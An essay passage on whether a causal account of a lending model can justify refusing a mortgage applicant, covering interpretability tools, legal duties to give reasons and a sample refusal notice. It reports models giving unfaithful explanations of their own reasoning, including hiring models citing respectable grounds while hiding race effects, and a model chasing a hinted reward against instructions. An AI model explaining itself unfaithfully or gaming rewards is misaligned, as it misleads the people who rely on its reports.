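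Dana sends the same application to both lenders. Every activation is identical, and so is the gap of +1.2, so she couldn't tell from the two accounts which lender each one came from. Northgate's refusal may well be justified, but Firststep's is not, because it refused her on a ground it had no right to use and had promised not to.

In *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, Taylor (2023) describes a related case in which a lender turns down a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. That history might matter because it indicates responsible borrowing, or only because it goes with affluence, which would arguably be less fair and could entrench inequality. More detail about why the factor matters would help in that case, but more detail about the model wouldn't help Dana distinguish Northgate from Firststep, because their models don't differ.

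A history that went back further than the model would include Firststep's careless purchase, and the accounts might then no longer match. But it would still leave out the law that makes the refusal wrong, because the law had no effect on the refusal. That lack of effect is exactly what Dana should complain about. Since the law isn't in the history, somebody has to look it up separately and compare the refusal with it.

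### One rule, two circuits

Now take two banks, Cedar and Elm, that may both properly apply Northgate's rule. Let H mean that the loan is above 85 per cent of the home's value, and S that the applicant has been in the job for less than a year. Their models work differently:

Cedar: deny if (H and S), otherwise approve

Elm: approve if (not H) or (not S), otherwise deny

Cedar's model checks for a combination of facts that rules an applicant out. Elm's checks for either of two facts that would qualify the applicant, and refuses if it finds neither. The two models always give the same result. Both banks refuse Dana, and both approve Omar, who has been in his job for seven months but wants only 60 per cent.

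If Cedar's refusal is justified, so is Elm's, and the banks could defend their decisions to Dana in the same words. It would be odd if she had a complaint against Elm just because its model first checks for grounds to approve her. Nobody would think two underwriters needed different justifications because one checked the loan first and the other checked the job first.

The circuits do have to agree on applications that the banks haven't seen yet. If Elm's circuit recognised "90 per cent" but missed "nine-tenths of the value", Elm would approve some people whom Cedar refuses. Lazar wants explanations to show whether a small change in the input would have altered a decision, and a circuit is good evidence about that. But the circuit matters here as evidence that the bank applies its rule reliably, and a different circuit could be just as reliable.

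### The argument step by step

1. If a complete account of its causes were enough to justify a refusal, two refusals with the same account would be either both justified or both unjustified.
2. Northgate and Firststep refuse Dana through the same mechanism, but only Northgate's refusal is justified.
3. So a complete account is not enough to justify a refusal.
4. If a justification depended on one particular mechanism, refusals with different mechanisms could not share a justification.
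5. Cedar and Elm refuse Dana through different mechanisms, and their refusals share a justification.
6. So a justification does not depend on one particular mechanism.

The mechanism still matters to whether a refusal is justified. Cedar's justification would not apply if a model refused Dana because of her race, even though Cedar's rule also excludes her.

### Who has to justify what to whom

Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, compare an explanation of a model with an unhelpful crash report. A driver wakes up in hospital, paralysed, after a wheel came off the car. The report describes the forces on the wheel stud and the broken molecules in the bodywork. It may all be true, but the driver wants Ford to justify why the wheel came off only a month after Ford serviced the car.

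They worry that technical explanations can even shield an institution from scrutiny. Suppose Facebook let users change their recorded sex, race or interests and see how their news feeds changed. A user might learn that he sees certain posts because he is a white man from Wisconsin who likes cats, and then stop asking why Facebook ranks posts that way. A lender could give Dana a similar tool, with sliders for the loan and her months in the job. She would find the 85 per cent limit within minutes, without the lender having to defend it.

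Gillis and Simons argue that an institution is accountable when it must justify its conduct to someone who can impose a sanction if the justification is inadequate. They want lenders to explain their goals, their training data and the outcome their models predict, and to give reasons for each choice, mainly to a regulator. They rightly point out that people struggle to use even simple disclosures, and that discrimination often becomes visible only across many decisions. But justifying a lending system doesn't justify every decision it produces. A regulator could approve Northgate's policy, data and model without knowing that a clerk had mistyped Dana's file.

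*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2022) starts from individuals' interest in "informed self-advocacy", which means having a say in the rules, planning around them and challenging mistakes. Someone who loses a job offer over her credit score can't object that the score is a poor sign of trustworthiness if she doesn't know the employer used it as one. She needs to know the rule and the main reasons in its favour. To plan, she also needs general information about causes, such as what tends to help people repay loans.

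Vredenburgh thinks people usually don't need the motivating reasons behind a single decision, because knowing the rule is often enough to find a mistake. An Australian government system looked for welfare overpayments by assuming that people earned their income evenly over the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights when she was entitled to benefits. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct their debt notices without knowing exactly how the system had handled their cases.

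This works as long as the system follows the published rule. If Northgate publishes its loan policy but the model responds to race, Dana could check her file against the policy and never find the fault. Vredenburgh would require a justification when a pattern of decisions suggests unfairness. Vredenburgh would also give people free expert help, partly because an expert who sees many cases can notice such patterns.

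Babic and colleagues think people often don't need an explanation of the mechanism. Doctors have used paracetamol for decades without fully understanding how it relieves pain. Patients trust it because of clinical trials and the institutions that oversee them. They argue that people can likewise trust a model that is reliable and justifiable even if nobody readily understands it.

Lazar responds to this kind of argument by saying that medicine is a special case, because researchers can run trials and doctors generally want what their patients want. A lender's interests can conflict with an applicant's, and its mistakes are harder to detect. For example, if Northgate refuses Dana, nobody will learn whether she would have repaid that loan.

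Lazar also distinguishes a "mere justification", which shows only that an act was permissible, from an explanation of how and why it came about. People subject to power need enough explanation to tell whether those who hold it are following proper rules and have the right to decide. They don't need every technical detail, and the explanation is owed mainly to the political community, not to each person affected. This account fits governments and dominant platforms best. Lazar counts decisions about credit as a form of power over people, but a small bank with many competitors has much less of it.

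*What We Owe to Decision-Subjects* (Grant, Behrends and Basl, 2023) argues that decision-makers owe people *consideration*, and that automated systems sometimes violate this duty. An earlier talk, *What We Owe to Decision Subjects* (Basl, Behrends and Grant, 2021), separated evidential from moral consideration and treated transparency as a requirement of these duties only in some contexts. Dana's case suggests what each kind of consideration might involve. Northgate might fail to consider her evidence if its software dropped the letter explaining why she changed jobs. It might fail to consider her morally if nobody there had asked how the one-year rule affects people who move to better work. An account of the model could reveal that the letter was missing, but not that nobody had asked about the rule's effects.

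### When the cause is what makes the refusal wrong

The best reply to the argument is that causes matter much more than the four lenders suggest. If a bank refuses Dana because she is Black, the refusal is wrong because of its cause. The bank can't put this right by pointing out that her loan was large.

Suppose Northgate's policy excludes Dana, but its model may not be following the policy. Three different accounts could lie behind the same gap:

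| What the account shows | From everything except race | From race | Gap | Gap without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race had no effect | +1.2 | 0.0 | +1.2 | +1.2 (deny) |
| Race contributed | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.2 | +0.8 (deny) |
| Race decided the result | −0.1 | +1.3 | +1.2 | −0.1 (approve) |

Dana's file, the policy and the letter B are the same in all three refusals. Someone who looked only at these would have to judge the refusals alike, yet the one decided by race is plainly discriminatory.

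Babic and colleagues can't easily set such cases aside. When they discuss who should get a kidney, they suggest that society may want to keep race out of the decision whatever the consequences. That is a commitment about what goes into a decision, so nobody can show that a model honours it without evidence about causes. (The evidence need not come from inside the model, since running the file under other names can also reveal an effect.)

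They also compare a justification with an appeal court's review. An appeal judge examines the reasons in the trial judge's opinion and doesn't ask what really led her to the decision. In a note, they accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant, but they regard this as an extreme exception. Courts can perhaps treat improper influences as exceptional because they know a good deal about judges and have rules against bribery. A lender has less reason to assume that its model is free of such influences. Researchers have already published examples of language models whose answers about borrowers seemed to depend on a loan number.

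Another of their examples is a simple, transparent system for allocating organs that weighs all the right factors but also reduces a patient's chances by a tenth if he drives a red sports car. They use it to show that understanding a system doesn't always increase trust. It also shows why understanding is valuable, because patients who knew only about the legitimate factors would have gone on trusting a system that didn't deserve it.

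The reply shows that causes are relevant to justification. An account of causes can even establish part of a justification, because "we applied our policy to you" is partly a claim about what caused the decision. But the account can't justify the decision by itself. Even if Firststep proved that race had no effect and that its model had followed the loan rule perfectly, it would still have applied a forbidden rule.

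The case is harder if race contributed to the refusal but didn't decide it. Dana then has a weaker complaint about the result, since she would have been refused anyway. But Northgate claims to hold everyone to the same standard, and it held her to a stricter one than a White applicant. She can fairly demand that Northgate repair the model, though this alone doesn't give her a claim to the mortgage.

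### Why it is easier to defeat a justification than to supply one

A justification fails if any one of its four elements fails. Suppose Dana is 90 per cent confident of each and treats them as independent. Her confidence in the whole justification is then 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If a perfect account shows that Northgate applied its standard correctly, her confidence rises only to 0.9³, or about 0.73. If it shows that Northgate didn't, her confidence falls to zero.

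A list of causes doesn't defeat a justification by itself either. The finding that Dana's race added 1.3 to the gap is an objection only because race should not count. But a lender that offers a justification makes claims that she can check. If Northgate writes that it refused her under its loan policy, and the account shows that her loan and job had no effect, the letter is false whatever anyone thinks of the policy.

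*Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) lists related benefits of disclosing how automated decisions work. Disclosure deters bias by exposing it, lets people challenge the basis of a mistaken decision, and gives organisations an incentive to understand and check their own systems. Firststep might never have bought its model if it had expected to disclose the rule.

If one justification for a refusal fails, another may still be available. Northgate's model might have responded to Dana's monthly payments relative to her income instead of following the loan policy, and Northgate may also be entitled to consider that ratio. Northgate would then have to withdraw its letter and defend that standard instead. It shouldn't switch justifications too freely. Babic and colleagues imagine a health service that treats the sickest flu patients first, finds that this produces a racial imbalance,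 and switches to treating the poorest first. Even if the switch balances the overall figures, the service still has to justify it.

Results can also defeat a justification without any account of the mechanism. In another of their examples, 50 White patients are ahead of 50 younger and healthier Black patients in a queue for kidneys. The chance that a fair draw would put all the White patients first is about 1 in 10²⁹, so hardly anyone would believe someone who defended the order as the result of a random draw.

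Taylor recommends judging automated systems mainly by their outcomes, because explanations may be impossible to obtain and it may make no sense to ask a system for its reasons. This is a good way to detect harm to a group, but it is less helpful to an individual, because approval rates can be nearly equal even when some decisions change with the applicant's name, as happened in the Bank of England researchers' mortgage study.

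### Good grounds that did not move the model

In the earlier case where race decided the result, Northgate's policy excluded Dana, and an honest underwriter who followed it would have refused her. But the model did not apply the policy and would have approved her if she had been White. Did Northgate have a justification for refusing her?

There is some case for accepting the refusal, since Dana had no claim to a loan under the policy. Lazar accepts that when a decision is right in substance, the person affected often has no valid complaint about a fault in how it was made, though he allows that the fault may violate her right to due process. The rest of the community may still object to how the lender used its power.

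However, Dana has her own complaint, because a White applicant with the same loan and the same seven months would have got the money. Northgate can't defend its decision by saying it applies the policy to everyone, because it would not have applied the policy to that applicant. The policy happened to give the same answer as the model in Dana's case.

Lazar wants procedures to protect people from such "accidentally justified decisions", since a process that is right by luck may be wrong next time. He compares people who rely on opaque systems with someone who makes every choice by horoscope and happens to do well. There may have been good reasons for each choice, but she didn't make it for those reasons. Similarly, Northgate could have refused Dana properly but didn't, so its refusal was *justifiable* but not *justified*.

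The difference affects what Northgate owes Dana. It should decide her application again without counting her race. If it has been enforcing the policy against other applicants, it may refuse her again, and this time the refusal can be justified. But if White applicants with equally large loans and short employment have been getting mortgages, Northgate has not been applying the policy to them. Enforcing it against Dana alone would repeat the unequal treatment, so Northgate would have a hard time defending any decision other than approving the loan.

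Her complaint would be weaker if the formal wording of the lender's text, rather than her race, had influenced the model. She would still not have received a decision under the policy, but nobody would have treated her as worth less than someone else. A new decision would probably be enough to correct that.

Good grounds for a refusal are also easy to find after the decision. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), an article on officials' use of generative AI, notes that these systems may reliably produce reasons for decisions that other software recommends. It asks whether making justification so easy is lawful and moral. Suppose Northgate has 20 published lending rules, each of which independently excludes a tenth of applicants. About 88 per cent of applicants (1 − 0.9²⁰) would then break at least one rule. A language model could find a genuine ground for refusing any of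 them, whatever had caused the decision. To tell whether the ground she was given was a pretext, Dana would need to know whether that rule affected her result, or whether Northgate lends to other people who break it.

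## Turning the account into a notice an applicant can understand and contest

A lender that wants to tell Dana what happened inside the model has to put it into sentences. An analyst could write them by hand, but that takes hours for a single graph, so researchers have trained language models to do it. The lender could also ask for an explanation from the model used to refuse her application. All three methods produce mistakes, which are harder to notice in fluent English than in a list of numbers.

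### A model that describes activations

In May 2026 Anthropic announced the natural language autoencoder, or NLA. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as three copies of one language model. The first is the model under study, which stays unchanged. The second, the verbalizer, receives the activations from one layer and position and describes them in English. The third, the reconstructor, receives only that description and tries to rebuild the activations.

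In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train the verbalizer and the reconstructor together to minimize the average reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², between an activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. A sparse autoencoder is trained the same way, but here ĥ is rebuilt from an English description. The closer the match, the higher the verbalizer's reward. The loss does not require the description to be readable English, or even to have anything to do with the activations. They got readable text by first training both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalizing the verbalizer for drifting from that style.

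They measure success as

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss / (loss from always guessing the average activations)

If guessing the average gives a loss of 1.0 and the NLA gives 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. The NLAs for three Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The method has found things nobody was looking for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model produced any, and before anything in the user's message plausibly hinted at it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

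For Dana, an NLA might produce something like this invented text: "Mortgage underwriting prompt that demands a single letter. Short employment history and high loan suggest caution. B is likely to come next." This text doesn't establish that her employment history moved the logit gap, even though it sounds like a reason for refusing her. An NLA describes what the activations contain at one point, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it can't show how the model computes its answer.

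The verbalizer is also a full language model, so it can make its own inferences. If the activations represent Dana's short employment history, it might add that her income may stop, because lenders often worry about that. Dana would then write a letter answering a concern that played no part in the lender's decision to refuse her.

### Why a close match does not prove each sentence

NLA descriptions contain invented details. One description of the activations for a couplet about a rabbit quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the text. Another named a particular chronicle as a source in a passage on Korean history that never mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found false claims like these at a substantial rate. Broad themes were more reliable than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.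 Anthropic therefore reads the descriptions for their themes and looks for independent confirmation. This is sensible for researchers looking for a hypothesis, but an applicant needs the details, because she can correct a figure such as "seven months" but not a theme such as "concern about employment".

Researchers disagree about whether more training makes the problem worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased as the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour. Chen worked with Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models rather than Claude, which may explain the difference. A modified method, which models the whole range of activations that could fit a description, kept most of the usefulness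 and slowed the growth in unsupported details.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) raise a more basic objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. They argue that a close match shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activations, not that it is true. If the verbalizer writes "seven months at her address" whenever an applicant has been in her job for seven months, the reconstructor can learn to rebuild the right activations from the wrong sentence, and both will score perfectly.

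*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a surrogate reconstructor, given a true description, picked the matching activations out of 40 candidates 95.0 per cent of the time, against 2.5 per cent by chance. When the researchers falsified one claim in each description, it still did so 94.9 per cent of the time. The false claim increased the angle between the rebuilt and true activations by 0.06 degrees, while substituting a description of different activations increased it by 23.86 degrees.

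The reason is partly geometrical. Every reconstruction already contains some error, and the false claim moved the result almost at right angles to that error. If the existing error has length 1 and the sideways movement has length 0.1, Pythagoras gives the new error:

√(1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.005

A change one-tenth the size of the error worsens the match by only 0.5%. Training therefore does almost nothing to make the verbalizer get that claim right.

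Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had tried something similar by deleting claims one at a time. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the match more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual texts were so noisy that the team calls the reconstructor a weak check on any single claim. A lender couldn't use it to decide which sentences to put in Dana's letter.

Dana's lender could instead test a sentence by editing it. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude a prompt that asked for an odd number but also indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description, rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The lender could change "short employment history" to "long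 employment history" in the same way and measure the new gap.

Šekrst and Geld caution that adding the difference may have much the same effect as putting the edited claim into the prompt. If so, the lender might as well change the application itself, which takes fewer resources and is easier to interpret.

The computation required is less of an obstacle for one applicant's case than for the researchers. Training an NLA for a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or about 576 chip-hours. Each description then takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a long transcript is impractical. Dana's lender would need descriptions of perhaps the last ten positions, or about 5,000 tokens. The main difficulty is knowing which sentences in those descriptions to believe.

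### Models that describe a graph

An attribution graph already contains measured links, so a model describing the graph has less freedom to make things up. *ADAG*, by Arora and colleagues, automates both the grouping of features and their description. For each group, it calculates how much each input word contributed to the group's activation, and how much the group raised or lowered the score of each likely next token. One language model describes these numbers. Another receives only the description and predicts the numbers, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual numbers.

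The researchers compared automatic descriptions with human ones for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The two did about equally well at describing what activated each group, with the automatic descriptions averaging 0.774 and the human ones 0.779. For each group's effect on the output, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.812 and the human ones 0.648. But some automatic descriptions did poorly, such as the one for what activated the "say Austin" group, which scored only 0.437, against 0.665 for the human one.

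The method might describe one group in Dana's case as "active on a small number of months in a job; raises the score for B". That is more useful than an NLA's text because it connects an entry in her application with an effect on the answer. But Arora and colleagues score each description on the same texts used to write it, and they keep the best of several attempts, so a lender should score the descriptions again on fresh applications. The lender should also check the short summary that another model writes from the two descriptions, since a detail can change at that stage too.

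*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) names features by fixed rules instead. The method runs a handful of short test prompts, records where each feature is most active, and uses set thresholds to assign the feature a name and a role. An auditor who doubts a name can trace it to the threshold that produced it.

They tested the names by suppressing the features for one state and amplifying those for Texas. With their own groups, the model switched its answer to "Austin" for 40 of 49 states. It switched for 38 with groups that a person had labelled for the Texas question, and for none with randomly chosen features. On other subjects, similar swaps worked for 77.8 per cent of pairs when the question was who wrote about a fictional character, but for only 18.9 per cent when it was a painter's first name. These are simple factual questions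 with one right answer, so a lender would need to run the same kind of test on mortgage applications before trusting the names.

### Asking the model why

The easiest way to produce the notice is to have the model that made the decision write it. But the model's account may be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, said that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. Inside the model, one path had estimated that the sum was near 92, while another had worked out that it must end in 5. According to the researchers, a model learns to describe addition by imitating the descriptions in its training text, but learns to add through a different process, so its description may not match its method.

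This is troubling for Dana because Claude's account described a valid method that leads to the right answer, so no one could have found the mistake in it by checking the arithmetic. Lenders' letters often cite short employment, so a model asked to explain her refusal could easily produce that reason whatever had moved the gap. When models' hiring decisions changed with the candidate's apparent race, their explanations gave similarly respectable reasons and did not mention race.

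The lender could avoid most of these problems by having its staff write one fixed sentence for each feature they had tested on loan applications, with software filling in the applicant's own figures. Staff could still use model-written descriptions to decide what to test, but would not send them to anyone.

### What the law requires

In the United States, Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender that refuses a complete application must notify the applicant within 30 days, and must either give its specific reasons or tell her that she has a right to them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must include every principal reason, even one whose connection with creditworthiness may be unclear to the applicant.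 It doesn't have to give a particular number of reasons, but according to the commentary, more than four are unlikely to help her.

Under the regulation, a lender also can't just cite its internal standards or tell an applicant that she failed to reach the qualifying score (text quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*). But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. In the commentary's example, the lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

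The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, effective 21 July. The abstract of the new rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lists changes on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes, but none to the duty to give reasons.

In the European Union, Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic involved in certain automated decisions about them. The EU's highest court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found her credit standing too weak. The court held that the firm must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" in a way that lets her understand which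 of her data it used and how.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it could also be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over only an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. If a firm objects that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs both sides' interests. National law can't make it a general rule to refuse access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

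Article 86 of the EU AI Act also gives people significantly affected by a decision the right to ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on most of the stand-alone systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness are in the high-risk class.

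It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. The Act's general date of application, 2 August 2026, has passed. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the 2026 amendments kept that date but postponed particular duties and kinds of system. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. Article 86 is not one of the technical duties on those systems, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a lender could reply that the classification has no effect until December 2027. Until a court decides, an applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR.

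### A notice for Dana

There is little sign that any lender or authority has sent an applicant a notice based on a model's features. The research describes audits and laboratory tasks, and none of the 13 banks in the European Central Bank's workshops reported using generative AI for credit scoring. But lenders don't usually publish refusal letters, so a case could have gone unreported. The following notice is invented and assumes the lender has tested its feature labels and switched off each feature in Dana's own file.

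> We refused your application because your loan is large compared with the home's value and you have been in your job for a short time. A computer model gave your application a score of +1.2, and we refuse applications that score above zero. Your loan, at 90 per cent of the home's value, added 1.4. Your seven months in your job added 0.7, mostly because the model treated a short time in a job as a sign that income may stop. Your income of $62,000 lowered the score by 0.9. The formal wording of our text added 0.3, and other influences together lowered it by 0.3.

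Under Regulation B, the notice's first sentence might be enough by itself. The rest goes beyond what the commentary requires, but gives the lender more chances to be wrong. If the feature labelled "short time in job" actually responds to any short period, the notice does not accurately describe a factor the model used. The "other influences" are also a risk, because large influences that nearly cancel would have a small total, which could hide a principal reason.

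The commentary accepts several ways of choosing the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among people who passed by a small margin. With invented averages, the comparison for Dana looks like this:

| Feature | Dana's contribution | Average for applicants who just passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan high relative to property value | +1.4 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
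| Short time in job | +0.7 | +0.1 | +0.6 |
| Formal letter | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Steady income | −0.9 | −0.9 | 0.0 |
| Everything else | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +1.2 | −0.2 | +1.4 |

The method picks out the loan and the job, as Dana would expect. It drops "formal letter" because the wording raises everyone's score equally. Dropping it is reasonable if the aim is to tell her how she differed from people who got a loan, but such a comparison can never reveal a fault that affects all applicants equally. This fault makes the lender's test stricter than anyone there intended.

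If Dana had applied in the EU, the notice would show much of how the lender used her data. It would still need to list all the data in the prompt, including any that seemed to have no effect. The score and its parts might also be too technical. The court considered the algorithm insufficient, and an attribution graph in an appendix would probably be insufficient too. The lender should also say what change would have produced a different result. If it thought the figures would let a competitor copy its model, it would have to show them to the authority or court rather than simply refuse to disclose them.

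Article 86 would require the lender to explain the model's part in the whole procedure, including whether a member of staff reviewed the result. The lender could not get this information from any analysis of features.

### Four things Dana might do

Suppose Dana has been in her job for seven years, but a clerk typed "months". A conventional reason code, such as "length of employment", would puzzle her without revealing the error. She might conclude that the lender wants ten years. She would see the mistake immediately in the feature-based notice because it gives the figure of seven months. But the lender could print that figure beside an ordinary reason code without examining any features.

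Listing features could even draw her attention away from an error. If the clerk had typed her income as $62,000 when it was $82,000, the notice would list her income as a point in her favour, and she might not think to check it. An exact copy of the application the model received would help her more than any of the explanations.

If Dana suspects that the lender used a forbidden ground, a reason code is almost no help, because the lender chooses what goes into it. A feature-based notice could in principle reveal that a feature for race had raised her score, but a lender is unlikely to volunteer this, and the absence of such a feature is weak evidence that race had no effect. An NLA's text would be no more conclusive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs can bring out a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. If a description of Dana's activations mentioned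 her race, she would have good reason to test her file under other names, but the description might be made up, and even a true one would not show that her race had changed the gap. Šekrst and Geld worry that regulators will treat these texts as testimony, and take the lack of any mention of a subject as proof of innocence.

A statement of what would have brought approval is the strongest evidence here, provided that the lender tests the right change. A court can understand the sentence "The model would have approved this application under a different name." Such evidence may also matter more in the United States than it used to. The law firm Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports that the amended regulation no longer recognises liability for disparate impact, under which a practice that harmed one group more than others could be unlawful without proof of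 intent. The CFPB now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A changed decision on Dana's own file is more direct evidence than a difference in approval rates, but it is unclear whether a court would call the discrimination intentional when nobody at the lender knew what the model was doing.

The feature-based notice is most useful to an applicant who wants to dispute the standard itself. From a reason code, Dana learns only that her employment counted, and the commentary lets the lender stop there. If she is also told that twelve months in the job would have helped, she learns roughly what the standard is, but not the reason for it. The feature-based notice connects her seven months in the job with a risk to her income. She can reply that she moved to a better-paid job in the same line of work, so the risk is smaller than the model's rule implies. The lender would still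 owe her a justification for the rule, but she would have a specific reason to dispute, as long as the connection is real. The lender should therefore include the connection only if switching off "income may stop" lowers the gap in her file.

If Dana wants to change her circumstances, she needs to know what would be enough. The reason code "length of employment" might persuade her to wait five months and apply again. The feature-based notice lets her work out that this would probably fail, because taking 0.7 from 1.2 leaves +0.5. It can't tell her how much less to borrow, since the contribution of +1.4 need not shrink in step with the loan. For that the lender has to run the model on changed applications, with results such as these invented ones:

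| Loan | Deposit | Gap after seven months in the job | Gap after twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $270,000 | $30,000 | +1.2 (deny) | +0.5 (deny) |
| $255,000 | $45,000 | +0.6 (deny) | −0.1 (approve) |
| $240,000 | $60,000 | −0.1 (approve) | −0.8 (approve) |

She could find another $30,000 now, or wait five months and find $15,000. Neither of the other explanations would have told her this, and the lender could produce the table without knowing anything about the model's features. But the lender decides which changes to test, so it might never try the one that suits her, such as adding a guarantor. It may also replace the model before she applies again, so it should tell her how long the figures will remain valid.

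### Would she understand it, and should she get it?

Most of the evidence that features are readable comes from machine learning researchers and language models, not from people like Dana. The volunteers who rated the biography classifier's features were machine learning researchers. Arora and colleagues scored their descriptions by how well a language model could use them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues relied largely on language models as graders, and found that the NLAs' writing got steadily worse during training. None of this shows whether an applicant would read "+0.7" as large or small, or would mistake the score for her chance of defaulting.

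A lender could test this fairly cheaply by giving people who have applied for loans one of the three kinds of notice and asking them questions with known answers, such as whether it would have been enough for Dana to wait until she had been in the job for a year. It should also give some of them a notice with a false label. If people found the false notice as convincing as the true one, their satisfaction with a notice would not be evidence that it had informed them.

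The danger that people will be satisfied too easily is central to the best-developed argument against such notices. In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023) start from the purposes that giving reasons serves in law: making decisions better and more just, supporting due process, respecting the people on both sides as capable of reasoning, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. They argue that automatic explanations given to the people affected fail at or are unsuited to all but the last. People may accept a decision more readily because it came with an explanation, even one that is unreliable or designed to manipulate them. They conclude that a right to explanation could, in some cases, do more harm than good.

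They mainly argue that a duty to give reasons affects the person who decides. An underwriter who knows she will have to explain a refusal thinks harder before refusing. A model computes the same logits whether or not anyone will explain them afterwards, and better tools for reading features don't change that.

The duty can still affect the people who choose and maintain the model. A lender that had to tell every applicant that its own formal wording had added 0.3 to the score would surely rewrite the text. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also seem too pessimistic about due process. Dana can correct a typing error, or challenge the assumption that her income may stop, even if no human decision-maker ever had those thoughts. But she can do so only if someone at the lender can review her reply and change the result, because feeding her letter back into the same model would not give her a hearing.
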